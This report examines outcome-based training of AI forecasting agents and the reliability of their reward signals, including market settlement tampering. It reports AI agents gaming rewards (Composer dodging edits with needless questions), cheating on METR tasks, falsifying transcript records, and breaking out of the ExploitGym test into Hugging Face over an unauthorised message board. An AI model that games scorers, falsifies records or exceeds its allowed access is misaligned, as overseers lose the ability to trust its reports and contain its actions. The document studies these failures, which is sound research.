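Dividing by the standard deviation stops the Brier score from reliably rewarding accurate probabilities. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7 and the model produces two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.8. If the event happens, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.04, so the higher forecast scores better by 0.12. If it doesn't, they are 0.36 and 0.64, and the lower forecast scores better by 0.28. Over many such questions the two effects cancel, since 0.7 × 0.12 and 0.3 × 0.28 are both 0.084, and they should cancel because both forecasts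 are equally far from the truth. The division makes the two margins the same size. Since the higher forecast scores better 70% of the time, training then pushes the model upwards. The same would happen with forecasts of 0.8 and 1.

The model trained with standard GRPO, which divides by the spread of the rewards, put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. It gave a chance of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke down into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such answers. Their most accurate model used a different algorithm, ReMax, which compares each reward with a learned baseline and doesn't divide by the spread.

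They tested the models on 1,265 later contracts. The ReMax result combines seven forecasts for each question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price at the same moment | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes clearly improved the model, and the ReMax version slightly outperformed o1, which was probably ten to a hundred times larger. But the market still outperformed every model by a wide margin. In a simulation, the ReMax model bought one share on every question, with one cent added to each price for costs. It made a profit of $52 on $433 spent, a return of about 12%, while o1 made $39. The simulation assumed that a share was always available at the quoted price, which a real trader can't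 count on.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, applied the approach to a model with 32 billion parameters. The model's Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error fell by half.

### Questions made from the news

Popular contracts are limited in number and concentrated on topics people like to bet on. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on questions that a language model writes from daily news about events that have already happened. Many of these questions are open-ended, so the forecaster might have to name the winner of an election and state how confident it is, rather than answer yes or no.

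The Brier score alone worked less well for these questions. When a model has very little confidence in an answer, being right hardly changes its score, so the researchers suspected that the score gave too little incentive to look for a better one. After they added a bonus for correct answers, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples, and its accuracy improved without worsening its Brier score. According to the abstract of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way forecast about as well as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. It also made fewer false statements on a test of factual knowledge.

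Questions that a language model generates from articles are easy to produce, but their answers get less scrutiny than the rulings on market contracts. Traders with money at stake will object if a ruling looks wrong, but nobody has a similar reason to check whether the model understood the article correctly when it wrote the question and answer.

### A new batch every evening

All three of these studies used past events, whereas Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that trains agents on events that haven't happened yet.

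Each day the system collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be 84–85°F. A language model removes questions that nobody could settle objectively, that don't matter or that are unsafe to publish. This leaves an average of about 2,047 questions a day, and the system keeps 500, balancing the subjects and dropping questions that are too similar.

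At 20:00 the agent starts work on these questions. It has to search the web at least once for each before giving a probability, and it makes four separate attempts. The system stores the searches, results and forecasts, leaving the reward blank. At 20:30 the next day, programs written for the different sources look up the outcomes. The system fills in the negative Brier scores as the reward, and the training algorithm uses the stored attempts to update the model. The updated agent then gets the next batch of questions.

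Han and colleagues trained three small agents from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days. When the researchers tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, accuracy generally rose over the eight days, while Brier scores and calibration errors fell. The gains covered most subjects. All three agents also improved on a separate benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they hadn't trained on. Some outscored GPT-5.4 with web search, though this comparison covered only five days, with at most 50 questions a day.

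Even a one-day delay causes a problem. Over five days of observation, the system discarded 35.65% of questions because it couldn't retrieve their outcomes the following evening, either because a website was late or because someone had postponed or cancelled the event. At that rate, eight days of training would have used outcomes for about 2,600 of 4,000 questions.

Discarding late answers wastes effort, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, and could also bias what the agent learns. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a different company will announce a deal, and 50 of the companies do. If websites report 45 of the 50 deals by the next evening but confirm only 20 of the 50 cases without one, the agent trains on 65 outcomes, of which 69% are "yes". The agent then learns to expect too many deals, even though every label is correct. Han and colleagues don't report whether questions with late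 answers differ from the others in this way.

They also admit that agents may find prices from Polymarket, Kalshi and similar sites during their searches. An agent that copied the price would have scored 0.151 in the test by Turtel and colleagues, better than any of their trained models. The reward alone can't show whether an agent has learned to weigh evidence or to find other people's forecasts. For some users that wouldn't matter, but an agent that relies on finding forecasts would be of little help on a question that no market covers.

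### How many outcomes it takes

An accurate forecaster still gets penalised when something unlikely happens, and training can't tell bad luck from bad judgment in a single case. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, which describes a benchmark for forecasting agents, work out how many outcomes are needed to tell two forecasters apart. If one forecasts b and the other p, the difference between their penalties on an event with true chance q has a variance of

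4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

If events have a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who gives them 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, and one who gives them 60% has an expected penalty of 0.22. By this formula, a researcher needs about 520 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. In a more typical case, where an agent's forecasts differ from the market's by 15 percentage points and its average penalty is 0.02 lower, about 350 outcomes are enough. If its average penalty were only 0.01 lower, the researcher would need nearly 1,400.

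Levy tested how this noise affects training, using school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. One version of a small model trained on the exact answers. For a second version, Levy replaced each answer with the result of a weighted coin flip, so an answer of 60 became 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. A third version earned rewards only for using the right format. After 512 problems, accuracy was roughly 75% with exact answers, 65% with coin flips and 67.5% with format rewards alone.

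Levy concludes that the noise usually makes the model worse. But the coin-flip results had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs, so that version wasn't clearly worse than the one that received no information about the answers. It is safer to conclude that training on 512 noisy outcomes didn't measurably improve the model.

Levy's attempt to train models on settled questions from two forecasting sites also failed. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy therefore replaced the outcomes with current prices from Polymarket's 512 busiest markets, and small models trained on these prices matched the market more closely than Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Training on prices removes most of the noise, but prices reflect traders' opinions, so a model rewarded for matching them also learns the traders' mistakes. The test used market prices too, so it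 measured how well the models imitated traders.

In a note added to the thesis, Levy regrets keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation and accepts that this weakens the results on outcomes. Turtel and colleagues dropped the division and used up to 110,000 questions, so their larger study is better evidence that a model can learn from outcomes alone.

A developer can also get more training out of each event by asking for forecasts at several dates before it settles. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent this way on 1,028 Polymarket events, which gave 3,965 event-date pairs. The agent practised in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment that replays past news up to a chosen date and hides the outcomes and market prices from the agent.

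Many of these questions had more than two possible answers. For those, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the answers and runs from 0 to 2, so the figures aren't comparable with those for yes-or-no questions. The agent scored 0.731 before training, 0.668 after training on one date per event, and 0.626 after training on several. The extra dates helped mostly with forecasts made more than a week before settlement. However, they don't average out bad luck, because all the forecasts for an event share the same outcome, and one upset counts against every sensible forecast.

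Ye and colleagues then tested how much training on outcomes had improved the agent's search for articles and how much it had improved its forecasting from them. They gave the articles found by the trained and untrained agents to several models that could not search for more. Reading the trained agent's articles instead of the untrained agent's improved these models' Brier scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better, and it scored 0.035 better even without articles. The agent had therefore become somewhat better at research, but had mainly learned to turn what it read into sensible probabilities. Its forecasts were still less accurate than market prices.

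They also found that restoring GRPO's division made the probabilities worse but left the choice of the most likely answer about as accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the damage.

### Answers that leak into the question

Training on past events avoids waiting for outcomes, but the agent may then have access to the answer. Xu et al. (2026) point out in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that settled questions may appear in the text a model learned from before its forecasting training. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using only events that took place after their base model's release. Such exposure is harder to rule out in *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe from the AI company Thinking Machines, because it uses a model with a reported knowledge cutoff in early 2025 that its publisher hasn't verified.

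A news archive can also reveal the answer. If a website updates an old article but keeps its original date, the model may read the result in an article that appears to predate the event. Turtel and colleagues used another language model to flag test questions whose articles contained information from the future, and removed those questions. The researchers who generated questions from news used only articles published at least a month before the answer was known. This leaves a wide margin for wrong dates, but it also excludes the most useful recent evidence.

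The choice of questions can reveal outcomes even if none of the articles do. Suppose a researcher collects settled contracts in June, and one of them is on whether a minister will resign by the end of December. The minister must have resigned, because otherwise the contract would still be open. A model could learn to answer "yes" to every such question without knowing anything about politics. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by including only contracts whose scheduled closing date had passed.

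A model can memorise outcomes during training. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, in chronological order, because repeating questions made it learn what had happened instead of how to forecast. Thinking Machines trained on events that closed before October 20, 2025, and tested on events first seen on or after that date. It excluded events first seen before that date that closed on or after it. It also kept all contracts on the same event in the same set, so a model couldn't train on whether Paris Saint-Germain won a football match and then be tested on whether its opponent did.

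With these precautions, the average Brier score on the test questions fell from 0.200 to 0.171 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.205 to 0.153 for GLM-5.3. Answering every question with the share of training questions whose answer was "yes" would have scored 0.229. The improvement was far from steady. Halfway through training, Qwen's score had reached 0.174, but 32 steps later it had risen back to 0.193.

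FutureWorld avoids most of these problems because its agents answer before anyone knows the outcomes, but it is limited to questions that settle within a day. A developer who wants an agent to learn about elections or drug trials has to wait months for each outcome or accept some risk of leakage.

### What the forecasters could reach

None of these forecasters could affect the outcomes, because they had no way to take part in an event or contact the people who reported it. Turtel and colleagues' model read headlines and produced a number. Ye and colleagues' agent could search an archive, read articles and run calculations, and the FutureWorld agents could search the web. The results show that a model can learn to forecast from outcomes, but they are no evidence that the signal resists tampering. An agent with more power to act might influence the events it forecasts.

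Other people may still be able to tamper with the labels, even though the agents can't. Turtel and colleagues' test includes a question about London's high temperature, and a temperature source used to settle contracts on similar questions has since come under suspicion of corruption.

### Accuracy and profit

Since prediction markets supply many of the questions, a developer might reward an agent for the money it makes there instead of for its Brier score. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, assumes that a model must predict well to profit. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that profit also depends on the timing and size of the bets. They cite the benchmark's 57-day results, in which six models lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi but an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket. The models could choose their own markets only on Polymarket, so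 the gap may reflect what they traded more than how well they forecast.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show that a forecaster's profit does not always reflect their accuracy, even without fees. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%, a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents, and a forecaster believes the chance is 90%. The forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the market price. But each contract is worth 60 cents on average, so the forecaster makes an expected profit of 10 cents on each one they buy.

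They also give the opposite case, in which three outcomes have true chances of 5%, 10% and 85%. The market prices them at 10, 89 and 1 cents, and a forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster has the better Brier score. If the forecaster bets on the first outcome, where it disagrees most with the market, it loses money on average, because each share costs 10 cents and is worth 5.

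Gu and colleagues find a way of betting that turns better accuracy into profit. For a yes-or-no contract with price b, a forecaster who uses the Brier score should buy 2(p − b) shares, or bet on "no" if the number is negative. The expected profit is then

(the market's expected penalty − the forecaster's expected penalty) + (p − b)² − the cost of moving the price.

In the example with the 50-cent contract, the forecaster buys 0.8 shares. Worse accuracy subtracts 8 cents and disagreement with the market adds 16 cents, which leaves a profit of 8 cents before costs. Because of the disagreement term, a forecaster can make money without being more accurate than the market. The model that Turtel and colleagues trained did so in their simulation, and nearly all of its profit came from questions on which the market price was between 40 and 60 cents.

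*Foresight Arena* is meant to measure a forecaster's advantage over the market without betting. Agents commit to encrypted forecasts before a deadline and reveal them afterwards, so they can't copy each other or change their answers. An agent's Alpha Score is the market price's Brier penalty minus the agent's own. If the price is 60 cents, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that copies the market always gets zero. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have so far published only simulated results, so their leaderboard doesn't yet rank any real models.

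The Alpha Score would expose a FutureWorld agent that had merely learned to look up market prices, but using it as the reward wouldn't stop an agent from learning to do so. The market's penalty is the same whatever the agent forecasts, so subtracting it doesn't change which forecast earns the most reward. Copying a good price would still earn more than making an independent but less accurate estimate. To prevent copying, the developer has to block the agent's access to the prices, as *Forecast-Dojo* does.

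## Observations of agents under test and in use

Unlike the forecasting agents in the training studies, an agent that writes software can influence what people record about its work. In 2026, several developers and outside testers described how such agents behaved under real scoring systems. Few of these accounts come from planned experiments, so they are better evidence that a behavior occurred than of how often it occurs or why.

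### Learning from users' responses

Cursor sells a code editor with an AI agent called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses its customers to train the agent. Cursor gives customers a new version of the model, observes how they respond to its work, and combines the responses into a reward. The cycle takes five hours, according to daily.dev's summary of the post, published under the same title.

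Cursor had already used the method on a simpler product that suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the product, which handles over 400 million requests a day, learns from the suggestions users accept and reject. The reason to do the same with a full agent, according to the machine learning course Daily Dose of DS, is that developers can easily simulate a computer but not the person supervising the agent.

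According to daily.dev, Composer learned to avoid negative rewards in two ways. It sent broken commands to its tools, and it put off editing code by asking users unnecessary questions.

A hypothetical scoring rule shows why an agent might learn to ask questions instead of attempting edits. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for an edit the user keeps, loses 1 for an edit the user throws away, and earns 0 for a question. If it has a 40% chance of writing an edit the user will keep, attempting the edit earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so asking is better. Under this rule, training favours a question whenever the chance of success is below 50%. The developer can't simply penalise every question, because some requests really are unclear.

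This is reward gaming, since nobody falsified the users' responses. The flaw was that the agent could influence which of its attempts were scored. FutureWorld also lost some labels, but its agents did not cause the loss. A coding agent that can keep its failures from being scored will tend to lose the labels it most needs to learn from.

Cursor still reported improvements in a test that gave different versions to different users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The first two measures are user responses, which are also what the training rewarded, and a user may keep an edit because they haven't noticed the bug in it. Cursor was also reporting on its own product, and it could describe only the exploits that somebody had spotted. Users notice needless questions quickly, but they would be slower to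 notice code that looked finished and failed a month later.

### Tests that reject correct work

Coding benchmarks judge a model's code with automatic tests instead of the user's opinion. SWE-bench (2023) takes its problems from bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source projects. The model sees the bug description and the unfixed code, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The model's code must pass all the tests to count as a solution.

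Some tests rejected correct repairs, even though they seemed like good ground truth because the fault was real and a human repair was known to work. For example, a model might be asked to stop a checkout page from crashing when the address is blank, while the test also requires the exact message "Address required", which isn't in the description. A model whose page displays "Please enter an address" would fail the test despite having repaired the crash.

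In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove flawed problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems from that set, which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found tests that reject working solutions in at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. The website Useful Machines says the 59.4% includes faults in the problem descriptions as well as in the tests.

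The tests ran as written and reported their results correctly. Nobody had tampered with anything, but the people who wrote the tests had made a bad rule for what counts as a repair.

OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems make up about 16% of the 500, and there may be more among those it didn't audit. If each of the 82 accepted only the original programmer's version, a perfect engineer who had never seen that version would score about 84%. A model could score higher by remembering the original repair, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of these repairs. The benchmark therefore made some models look worse than they were and others better, and nobody could tell which from the score.

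Auditing the problems a model repeatedly fails is a sensible use of engineers' time, but it finds only the labels or tests that wrongly reject correct answers. When a test wrongly accepts broken code, the model passes, so engineers never audit that problem.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too.

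Training on such tests would often give no reward for an honest repair and would instead reward agents that guessed, remembered or otherwise discovered what the test expected. Vaid created this situation deliberately in the laboratory with a faulty test, and the audits suggest that developers have been creating it by accident.

### One model, three scores

Even when a task is sound, evaluators must decide how to treat an attempt that cheated. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in June 2026 that this decision could change a model's measured ability more than twentyfold.

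METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR uses over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The model may work much faster than a person, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that it works for 11 hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

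METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or by using a method the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some attempts the model tried to learn about hidden tests, and in one task it obtained hidden code that set out the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
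|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the four cheating attempts, the model has solved three of the remaining six, or 50%. The same ten attempts can therefore put the model's 50% time horizon below 20 hours, above it or exactly at it.

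The usual rule, which counts cheats as failures, is right for a customer who wants to know whether he will get the work he asked for, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it had no way to cheat. Counting cheats as successes is a poor measure of engineering skill, though it partly reflects the model's ability to get past a scorer. Discarding cheats assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest. This assumption fails if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, and the model's behaviour then determines which tasks count, much as Composer's questions did. Discarding cheats also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

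METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models. It also warned that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Any cheating METR failed to detect counted as honest success, which also weakens all three figures.

OpenAI supplied the access and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

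Less direct accounts suggest that the problem predates this model. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item, reports that an earlier OpenAI model had a time horizon of 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours when cheating counted as success. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), an automated summary of a METR report, states that cheating was a factor in at least 16% of successful attempts at tasks of eight hours or more.

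Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that an agent built to exploit eight agent benchmarks scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving any tasks.

### A scorer that agents misunderstood

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other route.

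OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a separate report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without completing it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a second model would read their transcripts to check how they got the flag. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so an agent could have passed the test just by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to make the flag appear legitimately obtained.

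The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which would leave agents no honest way to pass those tasks. In its own tests, OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but such a high share is hard to explain unless agents went to the board because they were stuck.

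OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. About 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Early Fortune coverage (2026) described them as looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's August report likewise concludes that they wanted to find solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had AI systems label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The AI systems labeled 97 of the agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the AI systems had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

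Their reading is probably the better one, because many of the agents had already decided that their tasks were impossible and would have had little reason to look for a solution to steal. The percentages are less reliable. The two motives overlap, since an agent might want another agent's transcript either to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. Wijk and colleagues also had no time to check the labels in detail, and the labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack.

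The incident bears on two criteria from the formal models. One is that an agent shouldn't be able to learn the signal in advance. Normally an agent can't observe its own scoring, because it shuts down after submitting its work. But some agents on the board risked failing their own tasks so that the others could find out what the scorer did, and one of these attempts revealed part of the command that ran the scorer. Hiding a check from each agent separately may therefore not be enough if the agents can communicate.

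The other criterion is that corrupting the signal should leave whoever does it worse off. Several of the volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, because they had already seen the flag by a forbidden route. One reasoned that its prospects were perhaps already close to zero, so it was rational to sacrifice them. If a first offence is punished by taking everything, no further penalty remains to deter another.

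Expecting their transcripts to be checked didn't make the agents honest either. At least 20% of those studied showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified results. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents said they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people, and the falsified results were all small trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

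Nobody has established whether the effort improved any agent's score. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12, for unknown reasons, and Wijk and colleagues didn't closely examine what the others submitted. It is also unclear from the incident how often agents behave this way, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and the investigators studied only those that used the board. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers' agents have. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

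OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original anyway, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI reviewed its records after the incident and found that this kind of cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the models involved, although most cases were milder, such as finding an answer on a public website. OpenAI concludes that the rewards reinforced the cheating. This fits the results of the laboratory experiments, but OpenAI does not report training the same model without those rewards for comparison.

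## Case reports of market settlements that were corrupted or disputed

Even if a developer prevents an agent from tampering with the settlement of the contracts it trains on, traders may still tamper with it. Since 2025, journalists, regulators and traders have described several contracts that paid the wrong side or may have done so. The suspects are all people, and none of the reports mentions an AI agent taking part. An agent trained on these contracts would still have received any false labels.

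### Who decides the outcome

Kalshi has the final say on how its own contracts settle. *SoK* explains why a prediction market has less reason than a bookmaker to rule in its own favour. A bookmaker pays winners out of his own funds, so he might rule against them when a bet has become expensive. On Kalshi, if one trader pays 75 cents for "yes" on the New York snow contract, another pays 25 cents for "no", and the winner receives the whole dollar. The exchange pays out the same amount whichever side wins. Kalshi can still misread a source or the wording of a contract, but it would not profit directly from the mistake.

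Polymarket leaves rulings on market outcomes to UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and backs it with a bond, and that outcome stands unless someone else disputes it. In a dispute, holders of UMA's token vote, with each vote weighted by the number of tokens the holder has committed. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, while the others may lose some of their tokens. Software then records the result, and traders exchange each winning contract for $1.

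Token holders therefore make the final decision in a dispute, and they may have bets on the contract themselves. Some of these markets also let an administrator overrule a badly wrong vote. A court can't stop a wrong payout, but it may order someone to compensate the losers.

Mistaken settlements are hard to undo. Polymarket pays winners into digital wallets that they control, so it can't simply take the money back. Kalshi keeps traders' positions in accounts on its own books, which should make late corrections easier in practice, but its temperature contracts exclude revisions to the temperature data made after the contracts expire.

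Both procedures may change. Polymarket began rebuilding its system in 2026, with a new exchange, a new collateral token and new tokens to represent bets. *SoK* describes the original design. *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (Kar-Gupta, 2026) reports that the main US derivatives regulator published draft rules for prediction markets in June 2026. Anyone who collects labels from either market has to check which rules applied when each contract settled.

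### Two warm evenings in Paris

Until April 2026, Polymarket settled its contracts on the daily high temperature in Paris with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport run by Météo-France, the national forecasting agency. On the evening of April 6, the reading rose by about 4°C in 12 minutes, reached 22.5°C and fell back, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026).

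The station's temperature reading jumped again nine days later, on April 15. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and dropped to 16.9°C before it jumped to 21.9°C within 12 minutes, while the humidity plunged. On both days, the jump produced the station's highest reading of the day.

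One trader staked $119 on the second contract and made a profit of $21,398, about 180 times the stake, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Since a winning contract pays $1, the trader must have paid an average of just over half a cent per contract, which implies a market probability below 1%.

*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) describes the bet as one on a high of 22°C. Insurance Journal, citing Polymarket's data, describes it as a bet that the high would not be 18°C. Winning the second bet would be less of a coincidence, because it pays on any other temperature, but its price of half a cent implies that it was still considered unlikely to pay.

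The winner on April 6 turned a few tens of dollars into $14,000 with a two-day-old account, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Metoda incredibilă prin care a fost manipulat un pariu pe meteo*. Ta Nea attributes both wins to a single user, but most of the other reports describe two users, and nobody has publicly identified either. Together the two contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than twice the usual amount for a Paris temperature contract that month.

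### Was it tampering?

Members of Infoclimat, a French association that collects weather records, noticed the odd readings and told Météo-France. Infoclimat's vice-president, Sébastien Brana, says in El País' *Una subida de temperatura de hasta 35.000 dólares* (2026) that sensors sometimes fail, but rarely twice in such a short time by accident. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the second jump, which makes a real burst of warm air very unlikely.

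That leaves a faulty sensor or tampering. The bets are evidence of tampering, but the size of the payout makes that evidence look stronger than it is. Someone who buys cheap long shots every day will occasionally win one, and the press will hear only about the win. But Bubblemaps also found that the winning bet on April 15 was 20 times the trader's usual size, and the trader deleted the account after local meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause.

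Météo-France's technicians examined the sensor data and inspected the station. The agency has declined to say what they found, but after the inspection it filed a complaint with the airport police for interference with an automated data-processing system. Under French law, the offence carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a mid-July statement by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. ANJ said only that the sensors "may have been hacked", and it named no suspect and reported no charges. It had just ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website, but for promoting unlicensed gambling, so the block isn't a finding of tampering.

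### What a false high costs

If somebody did tamper with the sensor, the signal failed the first of the six criteria, because someone with money at stake could alter it. *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic, reports that the station stood behind a low fence with no camera, and that somebody added a small padlock once suspicions arose. An administrator of Polymarket's chat forum had earlier assured traders that airport stations were better guarded than others.

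The stakes came to less than $300, if "a few tens of dollars" has its usual meaning, and the two wins came to about $35,000. The main risk would have been punishment. The maximum fine is roughly ten times the winnings, so even ignoring prison, a gambler would lose money on average if the chance of paying the fine were much above one in ten. The regulator complains that Polymarket didn't check the identity of its French and European users, which makes a fine less likely. The bets were also placed on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which NPR describes as unregulated, so the American rule against contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation gave no protection.

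The contract also failed the criterion of independent measurements, because it relied on one station while others nearby recorded different values. If it had used the median of three stations, a jump at one would have left the result close to the readings from the other two.

Polymarket did not reverse the payouts. From April 19 it settled the Paris contracts with readings from another airport, Le Bourget. Ta Nea reports that Polymarket did not publicly announce the change. Aakash Gupta, a podcast host quoted by Clubic, objects that this replaced one exposed source with another. The switch may deter a person who knows only the first station, but it doesn't add any way to detect a false reading.

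Suppose a forecasting agent gave the 18°C contract a 99% chance on the evening of April 15. Its Brier penalty would have been 0.0001 if 18°C had stood as the day's high, but the jump raised it to 0.98, close to the worst possible. The change of airport causes a milder problem, because a developer who collects a year of Paris contracts gets labels from two places for what looks like the same question.

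### A map that nobody meant to settle bets

Temperature can be measured with an instrument, but for contracts on the war in Ukraine, Polymarket has often relied on a map drawn by analysts at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington. In November 2025 it offered a contract on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. Traders put $1.3 million into it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*.

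Shortly before the contract settled, someone at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) edited its map to show Russian control of an important intersection in Myrnohrad. The contract paid "yes", and the edit was gone by the next morning. There was no sign of this advance on the ground, and Ukrainian forces were still fighting for the town days later. A few traders stood to make as much as 33,000%, which means they had paid about a third of a cent per $1 contract.

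In a statement on November 17 that didn't mention betting, ISW (2025) admitted that somebody had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to the map. It apologised and said that staff had removed the edit before the next day's work began and that the edit had not affected its assessments.

Sources differ on when the map was edited. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the false advance appeared just before 10:48 UTC on November 15. ISW dates the edit to the night of November 15–16, Washington time, which began many hours later. The accounts would agree if 404 Media's time were from November 16.

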